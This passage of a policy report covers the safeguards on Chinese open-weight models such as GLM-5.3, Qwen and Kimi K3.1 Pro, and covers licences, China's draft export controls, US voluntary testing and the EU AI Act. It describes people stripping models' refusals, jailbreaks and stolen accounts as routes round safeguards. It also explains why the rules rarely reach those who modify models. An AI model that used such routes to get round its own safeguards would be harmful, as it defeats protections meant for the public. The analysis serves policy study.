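The delay was more useful for fixing software. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026), citing Axios, reports that Z.ai counted 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, including the Linux kernel. Z.ai also alerted affected organisations before publishing the weights and started a programme to check open-source projects for flaws. Two weeks is a short time to fix that many. If maintainers fix half of the remaining known flaws each month, they will have fixed about 29% after two weeks (1 − 0.5^0.5).

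The effect of the extra work on safeguards is harder to judge, because Z.ai published no comparison of the model before and after the delay. The refusals were not durable, since modified copies appeared online within days.

### At release: Alibaba keeps back its flagship

Alibaba took the strictest of these measures by withholding the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model. Users can't abliterate the model without its weights, and Alibaba can keep its system-level safeguards around it, though users can still try jailbreaks or stolen accounts.

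Ding and Anderson present the decision as part of a wider effort to limit offensive hacking, but there may also be a commercial motive, since a company that keeps its best model closed can charge everyone who uses it. The government's proposed controls also cover very large models, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba announced plans in September for models with 5 trillion to 10 trillion weights.

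The decision does not affect earlier Qwen models. People can still download and adapt the versions that made Qwen the most popular open family, and remove their guardrails. But if Alibaba keeps withholding its flagships, the Qwen models that people can modify this way will fall further behind its best.

### At hosting: what the new licences require

Many people will use a model as large as GLM-5.3 through a hosting company, and the developer can set conditions for those companies in the licence.

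Accounts of GLM-5.3's licence differ. Baptista and Chen call the model open-source, a term that usually implies a licence with few restrictions. Z.ai's page for the model, *GLM-5.3*, lists a custom licence. An article from the German trade site KIberblick, also titled *GLM-5.3*, describes the terms as close to those of the permissive MIT licence, with one exception. A company that sells access to the model and whose group earns more than $10 billion in 12 consecutive months must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to conduct it. IlSoftware.it also describes a review for large hosts. Some of the confusion may come from GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller version, which has an MIT licence.

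The $10 billion threshold covers the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, which already have security departments and reputations to protect. It almost certainly wouldn't cover the small service that SC Media described in September, which sells models stripped of their guardrails. The licence also permits modification and fine-tuning, so removing a model's refusals wouldn't in itself breach the terms KIberblick describes.

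Kimi K3.1 Pro's licence requires a company to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if it offers the model as a service and earns more than $20 million a year, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Z.ai's threshold is 500 times higher. Products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must also display the model's name. These terms look commercial, but Moonshot could use its agreements with hosts to require filters or checks on customers.

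A developer can enforce a licence only against someone it can identify and is willing to sue. The licence may influence a cloud company's lawyers, but a criminal with a private copy can ignore it.

### Government rules and whom they reach

Governments can impose duties on companies that would never agree to them in a licence. The main rules in China, the US and the EU focus on the original developer and have little effect on people who alter a published model.

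| Rule | Position in early December 2026 | Whom it binds | People who modify or host models | Weights already published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's export registration | In force since 16 October | Exporters of listed technologies | Only if they transfer the technology out of China | Completed exports are outside it |
| China's proposed export controls | Draft | Exporters of listed technologies | Only if they transfer the technology out of China | Excluded |
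| US testing framework | Voluntary | Developers that agree to take part | No known duties | No effect |
| EU AI Act duties for systemic risk | In force | Providers of qualifying models on the EU market | Only modifiers who make very large changes; hosting alone does not count | Covered, but copies can't be recalled |

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six AI technologies that the draft would ban from export and 17 that would need a licence (*技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, 2026).

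The proposed ban most relevant to hacking covers AI that generates malicious code and alters it to avoid detection, if it meets set thresholds and could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI that helps find software flaws would need a licence above certain benchmark scores. So would the weights, source code and architecture of any large model that meets at least one of three conditions, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026):

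- its developer trained it with at least 10²⁶ calculations;
- it has at least 2 trillion weights;
- it ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities.

The Straits Times' account suggests that the size condition applies only to models trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security or public safety. Both law firms treat training on such data as a separate ground for control. On their reading, a model with 2 trillion weights would need a licence whatever data it was trained on.

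Size is currently the most important of the three conditions. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI estimates that no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached 10²⁶ calculations and that the largest had used about a fifth of that. Four had passed 2 trillion weights, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. Kimi K3.1 Pro would now also qualify. GLM-5.3 is one of the best open models at hacking, but with about 750 billion weights it would not qualify by size.

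The number of weights is therefore a poor measure of danger, and a developer could design a model to stay just under the limit. The ranking condition could catch smaller models, but it is vague. ChinaTalk notes that the rankings could be based on overall performance, specialist ability, worldwide use, safety or training efficiency, and that the draft doesn't say whose rankings apply. A model in the top ten on one narrow measure might need a licence.

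The draft would make open release fairly easy even for models that meet a condition. The controls would not cover technologies already in the public domain, including those released as open source. Publishing a restricted model could qualify for an automatic licence, and Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes the commerce ministry as saying that such exports could go ahead once registered. The ministry also said that letting foreign customers use a restricted model over the internet would not count as exporting it. These rules would therefore not stop the hackers who prefer DeepSeek from using its online service.

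The exemption for public technology also means that the government can't control a model once it has been published. ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. Once the weights are abroad, someone there who removes the guardrails from the model or rents it out isn't exporting anything from China.

Preventing misuse may also be a smaller part of the draft's purpose than its ban on malicious code suggests. ChinaTalk describes the controls on leading models as mainly protecting Chinese intellectual property, and those on hacking tools as mainly protecting state security. Charles Li of TeamT5 told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees advanced cyber ability as a strategic asset. If so, officials may care more about keeping valuable technology in China than about whether people can remove a published model's refusals.

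The announcement's registration requirement took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before exporting any listed technology, and before completing exports already under way. Jincheng Tongda & Neal gives licensing a model's weights to users abroad as an example of such an export. Registration lets the government see what companies plan to export, but it is not a request for permission.

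The registration duty hasn't stopped open releases so far. A state broadcaster's social media account announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and licensing abroad, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights about three weeks after the duty began, although the model was over the proposed size limit.

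The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described it as a proposal on 3 December, in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). The final version could treat open release differently. China's economic planning agency also said in early November that it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers, which might eventually affect training and testing more directly than an export rule.

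### US voluntary testing

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directed US agencies to adopt a voluntary framework for reviewing leading models before release, develop classified tests of hacking ability, and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the framework was meant to give the government access to models up to 30 days before release, and the order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

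Only a review before release can prevent a mistake with an open-weight model. But developers do not have to take part or act on the results, and a Chinese company has less reason than an American one to cooperate. The UK and US institutes published their findings on Kimi K3's hacking ability four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights, and Moonshot released them anyway.

Lawfare calls the American system a licensing regime in practice, because the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw two models. The government might be able to use similar powers to stop an American company from publishing weights, but not to withdraw weights that are already public.

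The public can't tell whether or how the framework treats open models differently. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Axios had written in August that officials seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models as their abilities approached those of closed ones.

### The EU's duties for open models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, including Chinese and American companies. It exempts providers of free and open-source models from some documentation requirements, unless a model poses "systemic risk", meaning it could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations.

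The European threshold is a tenth of the one in China's draft. The largest Chinese models in Epoch AI's estimates, at about 2 × 10²⁵, would be well under the Chinese threshold but at twice the European one.

Providers of models with systemic risk must notify the European Commission, test the models against attack, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. They must also protect the models from theft, though this has little effect once the weights are public. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative there. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026.

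The Act does not prescribe a particular test for open weights, but a serious assessment of an open model would have to consider what happens when someone removes its refusals, as OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss did.

Most people who strip models would escape these duties. Under guidelines that the Commission published in 2025, someone who modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the change uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ calculations, a third is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The edit in Anthropic's study of the GLM-5.3 models took about 2,200 hours of chip time. If the chips had run at a full 10¹⁵ calculations a second throughout, the total would have been:

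2,200 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 8 × 10²¹

That is about 400 times too little. The guidelines use the amount of computing to judge how much a model has changed. This makes sense for added ability but not for removed refusals, because a tiny edit can change the model's behaviour completely.

Hosting someone else's model does not make a company its provider. If a developer uploads a model to a public library, the guidelines hold the developer responsible, not the library. The Act therefore gives Hugging Face no general duty to test models that other people upload with the guardrails removed.

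Unlike China's draft, the Act covers models already on the market. Providers that released models before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such an order could make a developer delete its official download page and stop companies from selling products built on the model, but it would not remove the copies on private computers.
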